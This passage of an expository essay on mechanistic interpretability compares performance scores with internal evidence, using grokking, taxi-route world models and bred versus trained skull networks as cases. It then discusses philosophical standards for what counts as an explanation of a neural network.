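| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises | The rotation method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | The network loses the memorised answers |

During the middle phase, removing the circles hurt the network's performance on the training sums more and more, so the network was coming to depend on them. The memorised answers still interfered with its test results, which improved only once weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, had removed most of those answers.

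Nanda and colleagues could define the measures only because they had already worked out how the trained network functioned. They say they can't predict in advance when the jump will happen, and that the measures apply only to small networks on this task. Developers who hoped to detect a dangerous ability in a large model before it appeared in tests would first need to know what the ability's mechanism looks like. Both measures also still rely on an ordinary score. The researchers used their account of the mechanism to choose which parts to remove, then measured the loss.

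### Taxi routes without a street map

The evidence from larger models is less clear. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The models learned to predict the next turn, and nearly 100 per cent of their predictions were legal. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

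Vafa and colleagues use a board game to show why making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has an internal map. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are seldom full.

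They therefore used stricter tests. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, a model with a correct map should allow the same onward turns after both. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and over other streets. When they forced the shortest-route model to take a random detour at 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and with detours at 10 per cent of turns it fell to 8 per cent.

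They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. But the tests behind this conclusion use only the models' outputs, so they are a better kind of performance score rather than an account of the mechanism. The same failures could come from a bad map or from a good map on which the model loses track of its location.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found evidence for a good map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. They also edited the activations, subtracting the direction for the taxi's real intersection and adding the direction for another one next to the destination. In 200 tests, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared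 with 8 per cent when they used the direction for a random intersection.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to superposition. The model stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions, with nearly all of their variation in 244 dimensions. On long routes still far from the destination, the signal for the real position weakens and a wrong intersection can become more active. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When they kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of routes without illegal moves rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score for matching continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their account, but 0.69 is well short of 1, so either the correction was imperfect or the model has other problems.

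Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the shortest-route model. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of its intersections to the same standard, and the model succeeded on none of their detour tests.

### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that output the same image of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from each generation. The researchers used ordinary training to produce the second, which has the same architecture.

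Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display it as an image. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appeared early and later neurons reused it. Some neurons corresponded to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, the layers showed irregular patterns, and the two sides became symmetric only at the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the whole face.

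Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits their ability to generalise and learn.

Kumar and colleagues addressed the objection that the trained network might look orderly if they viewed combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They tried an alternative set of combinations and also changed the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. A more serious limitation is scale, because each network draws just one image and their evidence from large models is indirect. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but got the same sum wrong each time with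 chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had no single procedure for addition, but wrong answers can have other causes.

In later work, two members of the team, Lehman and Stanley (2026), found that the difference matters when the networks learn something new. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, they repeatedly trained networks to open the skull's mouth and close it again, using only the pixels in that region. After 30 rounds, the bred network still drew the rest of the face well, while the ordinarily trained network's face had deteriorated, even though they had searched for the settings that helped that network most.

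The comparison favours the bred network in one respect, because the pictures of the open mouth came from changing one of its own weights. Lehman and Stanley therefore repeated the test with changes made by an image-editing model. The bred network kept its advantage on the two edits they report, though they say that some of the edits they tried worked less well than others. When they trained the networks to paint an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, all of them, including the bred one, deteriorated badly.

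These differences were not visible in the skull, but a test of forgetting is also a performance score. Similarly, the taxi models showed their weaknesses when forced to take a detour. A difference in mechanism may show up in the outputs if researchers think of the right test, and looking inside the network is one way to find that test.

### What scores do better

A performance score can cover the whole system. A count of red stop signs in the generated images depends on the text encoder, every denoising step, the guidance and the decoder. It would also reflect an error in one of FLUX.1's later blocks, which the attribution graphs leave out.

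Scores also take less work to produce than mechanistic accounts. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis of a one-layer network took a lot of manual effort. Scores are easier to compare, too. Developers can give the same questions to two models with different architectures, while even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model may produce different lists of features. A score may be enough for choosing between methods. AxBench, for example, showed that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with features.

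Outputs can also refute a mechanistic account. The Clock formula predicts that the score for the right answer won't depend on the difference between the two numbers being added. In the Pizza network it clearly did, which ruled out the Clock before anyone had worked out what the network was doing instead. The evidence was the pattern of scores across thousands of sums, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

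A performance score can also keep researchers from overrating a good explanation. In the first experiment, for example, features chosen by co-activation corrected the colours in FLUX.1's pictures about as often as features from the graph did.

### Scores for explanations

Researchers also score mechanistic accounts, and these scores have their own weaknesses. After isolating single circles in the Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues compared its output scores with the Pizza and Clock formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance, but the Clock formula, which describes the wrong algorithm, still explained about 75 per cent. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, the Clock formula might have seemed a good partial explanation.

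Faithfulness can mislead in a similar way when researchers calculate it from averages. Suppose the full model's preference for the right answer is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit alone gives 6 on one and 2 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4, so its score would be perfect even though it differs from the model by 2 on each prompt. Comparing the two prompt by prompt would reveal these errors.

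A proposed mechanism can perform better than the network it describes. When Nanda and colleagues restricted most of the neurons' activity to the terms their formula needs, the loss fell by 77 per cent. This is good evidence that the formula captures what makes the network accurate. But since the loss changed, the formula leaves out something the network does, which a faithful description would have to include.

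Sparsity scores reward explanations with few active parts, so an autoencoder can improve its score by merging two features that often occur together. A circuit that includes the entire model is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Researchers therefore have to report faithfulness and sparsity together, but an explanation can do fairly well on both and still be wrong. Automatic scores for how well a description fits a feature have also been about as high for some random networks as for trained ones.

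Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that simplicity is hard to measure by counting parts, because it isn't always clear what counts as one part. They also distinguish accuracy from fruitfulness. An explanation is accurate if it fits the data that researchers had when they developed it, and fruitful if it also fits data they obtained later:

$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{original data} \mid E), \qquad \text{fruitfulness} = P(\text{new data} \mid E)$

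where $E$ is the explanation. Fruitfulness is much harder to achieve by adjusting an explanation until its score looks good, especially when the new data come from a situation where rival explanations disagree. Leaving a network only one circle is such a situation, because the Clock and the Pizza predict different mistakes.

### Which evidence answers which question

Scores are usually better for finding out how often something happens, and internal evidence for finding out why. Some questions need both.

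| Question | Performance scores | Evidence about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two generators makes better images? | Human ratings answer this; FID helps but can mislead | Not directly |
| How often does a white stop sign come out red? | Counting gives the answer | Suggests why it happens, but not how often |
| Does a network use the Clock or the Pizza? | Accuracy can't settle it; the detailed pattern of outputs can rule one out | Isolating a circle separates them |
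| Is a new ability forming before the test results improve? | Ordinary test scores may stay flat | Yes, if researchers already know the mechanism |
| Can a taxi model cope with detours? | A detour test answers this | Can suggest which routes will be hard |
| Does a taxi model fail because of a bad map or because it loses its place? | The stricter tests so far don't separate these | Probes and interventions can |
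| Will further training damage what a network has learned? | Only by trying it and measuring the damage | The organisation of small networks gave some warning |
| Is a proposed mechanism wrong? | Yes, if it predicts the wrong outputs | Yes, if interventions have the wrong effect |

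## Whether mechanistic accounts are scientific explanations

Researchers can look inside a network and find that it adds by the Clock method rather than the Pizza method. Whether this finding explains the network, as biology explains digestion, depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science disagree about that, and defenders and critics of mechanistic interpretability often start from different answers.

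### Laws, interventions and mechanisms

In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from premises that include at least one general law. For example, a balloon swells in a warm room because it contains gas, and all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. The law must not be true by accident. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example, every member of a school board might be bald, but that wouldn't explain why any one of them is bald.

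Deducing a fact from a law doesn't always explain it. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also use the same equation to calculate the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

In a 2003 book, the philosopher James Woodward avoids this problem by asking what would happen if somebody intervened. Shortening the pole would shorten the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its end would not change the pole. On his account, a cause explains an outcome if changing the cause would change the outcome. Ablation and activation patching fit this standard well, since each changes one thing and measures the result.

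In a third tradition, explaining something means showing how it works. In 2000, Machamer, Darden and Craver described a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they produce the phenomenon from start to finish. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies this description to image classifiers. The entities include neurons and filters, the activities include convolution, and the process ends when the network assigns a probability to each class. Mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms, and an explanation usually stops at parts that people in the field take for granted.

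Carl Craver added a test, mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole system does, and making the system do it should change the part. For example, if a neuron helps a language model close quotation marks, disabling it should make the model fail to close them, and giving the model an open quotation should change the neuron's activation. A neuron that only keeps other activations at a workable scale might pass the first half of the test for almost any behaviour but would fail the second.

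Even if a part passes an intervention test, its role may still be unknown. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but the birds recover their song after researchers permanently destroy the region. The sudden silencing had also disrupted circuits further along, so its effect didn't reveal what the region itself does.

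Researchers can know what each part of a system does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice preparing to move, in which activity in both halves of a motor region predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the normal pattern of activity quickly returned, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the waiting period ended. Together, these results showed that either half can hold the plan and help the other recover it. Researchers who ablate attention heads one at a time could miss this kind of redundancy in a network.

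### How something could work and how it does

A how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually explanation describes the one that does. A programmer who had never looked inside a trained network could have invented the Clock algorithm as a way for transformers to add. The Clock would be a how-possibly explanation of addition in a network that uses the Pizza algorithm, but it would be false as a how-actually explanation.

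*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) summarises a requirement that Craver and Kaplan proposed in 2011. For a model to explain a phenomenon and not just describe it, at least some of the model's variables and dependencies must correspond to real components, activities and causal relations in the target system. A formula that predicts every answer a network gives could still fail this requirement.

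An attribution graph begins as a how-possibly explanation because it describes a replacement model. Interventions on the original network can turn parts of the graph into a how-actually explanation, one link at a time. In a graph with hundreds of links, researchers may have tested only a handful.

### Explaining a network as a whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that most research on explaining AI can't show how a system works as a whole. They call its usual approach divide-and-conquer, because researchers develop separate methods for separate users and questions. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to show which parts of an input mattered for one decision. Another identifies changes to a person's data that would have led to the decision they wanted. These explanations can be useful, but together they don't provide an account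 of the system that predicts its behavior in unfamiliar situations.

Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Researchers found that sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone, which ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted. A method that highlights the important parts of a picture would have highlighted the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Inside the model, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written text about it, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

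They recommend that researchers study networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a behaviour into simpler functions, finding the part that performs each one, and then trying to rebuild the behaviour from the parts. Their main example is a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves and has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers who found it traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. They also used synthetic images to show that the neurons weren't detecting only particular curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the proposed algorithm, and this network responded to images in much the same way as the original.

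Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilt circuit a severe test, meaning one that a false account would probably have failed. It is a harder test than labelling neurons, but on its own it shows only that the algorithm is one way to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes from tracing the original weights.

The curve circuit also lies within the first five convolutional layers, so it falls well short of the whole-system account that Kästner and Crook say safety requires. They make a good case that such an account would be valuable, but their example doesn't show that anyone can produce one for a large model. Their definition of mechanistic interpretability is also unusually broad. It includes representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

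### Explanations that a network already contains

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic explanation more narrowly, requiring an explanation of a network to meet four conditions. Most of the examples in the last column are theirs.

| Condition | Meaning | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network itself, not the larger software system around it | Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading its written reasoning |
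| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist | A pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed it |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a continuous chain of causes, without gaps | A rod expanded because all metals expand as they get hotter |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong | An account that would fit any result |

The rod example would satisfy Hempel and Oppenheim, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would require it to include the fact that hotter atoms vibrate more and therefore sit further apart on average. They regard explanations outside their definition as a different kind of interpretability, not as worthless.

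The ontic condition is hard to check, because nobody can see a feature directly. One way to check it is to use the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for deciding whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the model misrepresent the property. The Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku met the third criterion, because the edited model answered as though Dallas were in California.

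Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their definition on the Explanatory View Hypothesis. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that some internal structure must use them. In their view, this structure is an implicit explanation of what the network does, and they call the ideal account of it the ur-explanation. Researchers' explanations can then be right or wrong about the network's internal structure, rather than just plausible and consistent with its outputs.

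They use this idea to define explanatory faithfulness. Suppose an explanation $E$ implies that the activations at layer $i$ should be $s_i$, while the network's real activations are $x_i$. The explanation is faithful to the extent that

$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i, \text{ for inputs from the chosen data}$

An explanation is faithful in the weaker, behavioural sense if it gives the same outputs as the network. Suppose a network turns 3 into 8 by adding one and then doubling. An explanation that doubles first and then adds two gives the same output for every number. But its intermediate value for 3 is 6, where the network's is 4, so it is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

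A printout of every calculation in the network would pass the stricter test perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that it would be a formal proof that the network gives a certain output, but it would be far too long to help anyone understand why. A useful explanation has to compress the calculation, which loses some accuracy. They accept that the right balance between compression and accuracy depends on what the explanation is for. Guaranteeing safety requires more detail than roughly steering a model.

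### Would success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend their view with an argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories predict new results so well that it would be a miracle if they weren't at least approximately true. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts well probably represents real features of the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's account of the network. The account is probably close to what the network does if it predicts the activations at each layer and interventions show that those activations are genuine representations.

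The taxi model trained on shortest routes is a problem for the first step, because it predicted turns very well even though researchers could find little of Manhattan's map in its activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the model didn't generalise, since it failed on detours. But then their argument applies only after somebody has tested a model in situations where a bad map would cause errors, and few people have done this for large models.

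The second step is more convincing because predicting activations layer by layer is difficult. Few accounts manage it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the account of modular addition may do so, and note that other explanations noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

Even a faithful account would be useless if nobody could understand it. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people can't grasp even with help. They conjecture that most of what matters in a network is within human understanding, and call this the weak Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They leave the argument for this principle to future work, though they think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

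### Choosing between explanations

Meeting all four conditions doesn't settle which of two explanations is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two teams analysed the same network on an algorithmic task and gave contradictory accounts of its mechanism that both appeared valid. To compare such accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, fruitfulness, precision (ruling out more possible results), consistency, simplicity and an appeal to general laws.

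Another virtue is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation connects separate observations. For two observations $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is

$\log \dfrac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \, P(x_2 \mid E)}$

Suppose a generator is prompted for white stop signs and draws a red one in each of two pictures. One account treats the colour of each sign as a separate coin toss, so each red sign has a probability of 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.25, and the account's co-explanation is zero. Another account attributes the colour to a signal that is either on in both pictures or off in both. Each red sign still has a probability of 0.5, but so does the pair, which makes the co-explanation log 2. The second account has the higher co-explanation because it treats the two red signs as effects of one cause.

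They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit would raise the value of

$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$

where $k$ measures its complexity. Somebody could save an account of red objects from an awkward result by adding an exception for strawberries. The edit would improve the fit, but it would be worth making only if the fit improved by more than the added complexity. Otherwise, people could protect any explanation from any evidence.

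Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four approaches and find that current methods often neglect simplicity, general principles and the connections between observations. They are most hopeful about compact proofs, in which researchers use an account of a network's mechanism to prove a minimum level of performance. The formulas for measuring an explanation's virtues are hard to apply to most other accounts. An attribution graph, for example, doesn't assign a probability to every possible result, so researchers would still have to judge many of its virtues informally.

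### Does an explanation have to be unique?

If a network has one true mechanism, a method that returns thousands of incompatible explanations can't have identified it. The clearest case is a tiny XOR network for which researchers found about 45,500 explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument from miracles supports only the conclusion that a successful account is approximately true, and several accounts might be equally successful.

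Their stricter kind of faithfulness does rule out some alternatives. The neuron that counted as "or" or "and", depending on the cut-off, had three possible activations. Each reading allows only two values, so neither predicts all three. The description "adds its inputs" predicts them exactly, but it is arithmetic rather than a logical step. Describing every neuron this way would bring the account closer to the printout again.

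Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question what they see as a common, unexamined assumption in the field that each network has One True Decomposition into parts. For instance, when a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several narrower ones, researchers tend to treat this as a failure to find the real features. Biologists do not expect one correct level of description. A neuron's firing is a single activity in an account of a brain circuit, while another, equally real account explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels.

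Williams and colleagues therefore favour explanatory pluralism, in which researchers use different descriptions for different purposes and judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good reply when accounts differ in detail. For example, the Clock is a more detailed account than the abstract algorithm it may share with the Pizza.

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for ICML 2026, offers a way to tell when accounts compete. It classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies this scheme to research on grokking and on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. One account of grokking might describe how the finished network adds, and another how weight decay removed the memorised answers.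 These accounts differ in temporal scope, so both can be correct.

Pluralism doesn't settle conflicts between explanations at the same level, such as those of the XOR network. When accounts disagree about details, Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same as the details change. They cite research in which separately trained autoencoders learned different features that spanned much the same space. They also cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across model sizes, although different components carried it out.

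So it seems too strict to require one explanation at all levels, but reasonable to require that explanations at the same level not contradict each other. Perhaps only an account of what stays the same meets this requirement. Such an account would give a developer who wants to correct a particular model less information about which neuron to edit.

### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes understanding a network from using it to learn about something else, such as disease. In her view, scientists can learn about a phenomenon from an opaque model, and the usual obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

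Suppose a network detects cancer in photographs of skin. Doctors have a reason to think it has found a real connection, because independent medical evidence shows that the appearance of a mole can indicate cancer. A complete circuit diagram would not provide this evidence, because the network might have learned to detect something that merely accompanied cancer in its training photographs, such as a ruler beside the mole. The diagram might reveal that the network responds to rulers, but doctors would still need medical knowledge to tell that rulers are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

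Sullivan later added that the important things inside a model are the high-level features it relies on, not the details of how it works. Interpretability research is still useful on this view, because those features can be difficult to identify from the outside.

Jensen (2026) writes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan compares machine-learning models to the toy models scientists use. Until researchers reduce the link uncertainty, such a model provides only a how-possibly explanation of its target. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* applies the idea of how-possibly explanation to human language. If a language model handles a grammatical construction, it shows one way a system could do so. That explanation becomes more credible if models with different architectures and training data behave the same way, but their agreement doesn't show that people use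 the same method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think less can be learned from an opaque model, because people need to know the reasons behind a model's predictions to do science with it. They hope, for example, to learn new biology by studying the inside of a protein model. Hu and colleagues take a position between these views. They treat a mechanism in a model as a source of precise hypotheses about the world, which scientists then have to test with other data or experiments. This seems the safest approach, because it uses the mechanism without assuming that nature works like the model.

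Link uncertainty matters less when the goal is to explain the model itself. For example, the features FLUX.1 uses to generate a red stop sign don't need to provide information about real stop signs.

### Explanation without parts

Some philosophers deny that an explanation has to describe a system's parts accurately. Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a very simple model can explain a pattern if we can show why most of the system's details don't affect it. For example, water and air consist of different molecules, but under suitable conditions they swirl past an obstacle in the same way. A computer model in which identical particles hop around a grid can reproduce this pattern. Batterman and Rice would say that the model explains the flow if physicists can show why the differences between the molecules, and between molecules and hopping particles, don't affect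 the pattern.

*Modeling Multiscale Patterns* describes systems that behave similarly despite large physical differences as members of a universality class. It argues that scientists often look for the simplest member of the class instead of a mechanism that all the members share.

Critics doubt that this is a separate kind of explanation. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if the grid and the water are simply two members of one class, the view can't account for why the grid explains the water and not the reverse. He also argues that the view risks becoming the ordinary one, that a model explains because it shares the relevant features with its target. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that the renormalization group, a mathematical technique that Batterman and Rice propose for showing which details are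 irrelevant, can't show this by itself.

### Addition, red stop signs and local denoising

These standards give different verdicts on the account of modular addition, the colour circuit in FLUX.1 and the locality theory of diffusion models.

| Standard | Modular addition | Colour circuit | Locality theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from a general law | Partly | No | Partly |
| Identifies causes that change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Partly |
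| Describes organised parts and activities | Yes | Partly | No |
| Matches the network at each layer | Closely | Not shown | No |
| Makes predictions that could fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The account of modular addition explains how one small transformer gets its sums right. It identifies the parts (directions that place numbers on circles), the operations on them and the order of those operations. The circles also pass both halves of Craver's test, since removing a circle makes the answers less accurate and giving the network different numbers moves the points on the circles. The formula doesn't match the network perfectly, because the network performed better once researchers had removed activity that the formula leaves out.

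This account is weaker as an explanation based on general laws. The trigonometric identities always hold, but there is no law that transformers add by rotation, since the Pizza networks add in a different way. A description of the finished network also doesn't explain why training produced a Clock instead of a Pizza.

The colour circuit explains why FLUX.1 tends to draw certain objects in their usual colour when the prompt asks for another. It does best by Woodward's standard, because suppressing a few features usually produced the requested colour, and in the replications these features worked better than ones chosen without a graph. But the graphs leave out how attention works, the links between denoising steps and most of the network's blocks. The circuit therefore does not meet the requirement that a mechanism be a continuous causal chain, and is best described as a sketch of a mechanism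 with some well-tested links.

As with the zebra finches, showing that the features affect the outcome doesn't establish what each one does. The ruined blue strawberries suggest that some features also help FLUX.1 draw the object itself.

The condition that explanations be model-level is awkward for diffusion models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi developed it with language models in mind, where the network outputs probabilities and other software picks the token. By analogy, the denoiser would be the model, and the repeated steps, the guidance and the image decoder would belong to the surrounding system. Mechanistic interpretability would then cover the denoiser's contribution to each step, but not the finished picture of a red sign. Relaxing the condition seems more sensible than excluding the pictures that people want to explain.

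The locality theory explains why small convolutional diffusion models make new images and why some of their garments have too many sleeves or legs. It comes closest to Hempel and Oppenheim's pattern of explanation, since the generated image follows mathematically from the training images, the starting noise and two restrictions on the denoiser. But its general premise, that trained networks approximate the best denoiser these restrictions allow, has exceptions. It fits networks with attention much less well, and a network trained for long enough may start to copy its training images.

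Kamb and Ganguli's version also has something of the flagpole problem, because it takes its patch sizes from a network's outputs and so can't explain those sizes. Lukoianov and colleagues partly solve this with pixel correlations. Their experiment with the letter W also meets Woodward's standard, because adding the letter to the training images changed the area the network was sensitive to.

The theory isn't a mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because the network can't be carrying out the formula's steps. Kamb and Ganguli, however, describe the theory as mechanistically interpretable.

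Batterman and Rice's view fits the theory better. U-Nets and diffusion transformers have different parts but depart from the ideal denoiser in similar ways, which suggests that many internal details don't matter for this pattern. To complete a minimal-model explanation, researchers would have to show why those details don't matter and where the similarity ends. Pixel correlations are part of the answer. Lange's objection applies here too. The formula may explain the pictures simply because it shares a real property with the networks, namely that each output pixel depends mainly on its surroundings.

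*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes that mathematical theories of training could explain how mechanisms develop, while interpretability research supplies the findings for those theories to explain. For the locality theory, researchers would need to find the compact method a trained denoiser uses to approximate the formula, then show why training leads to it.
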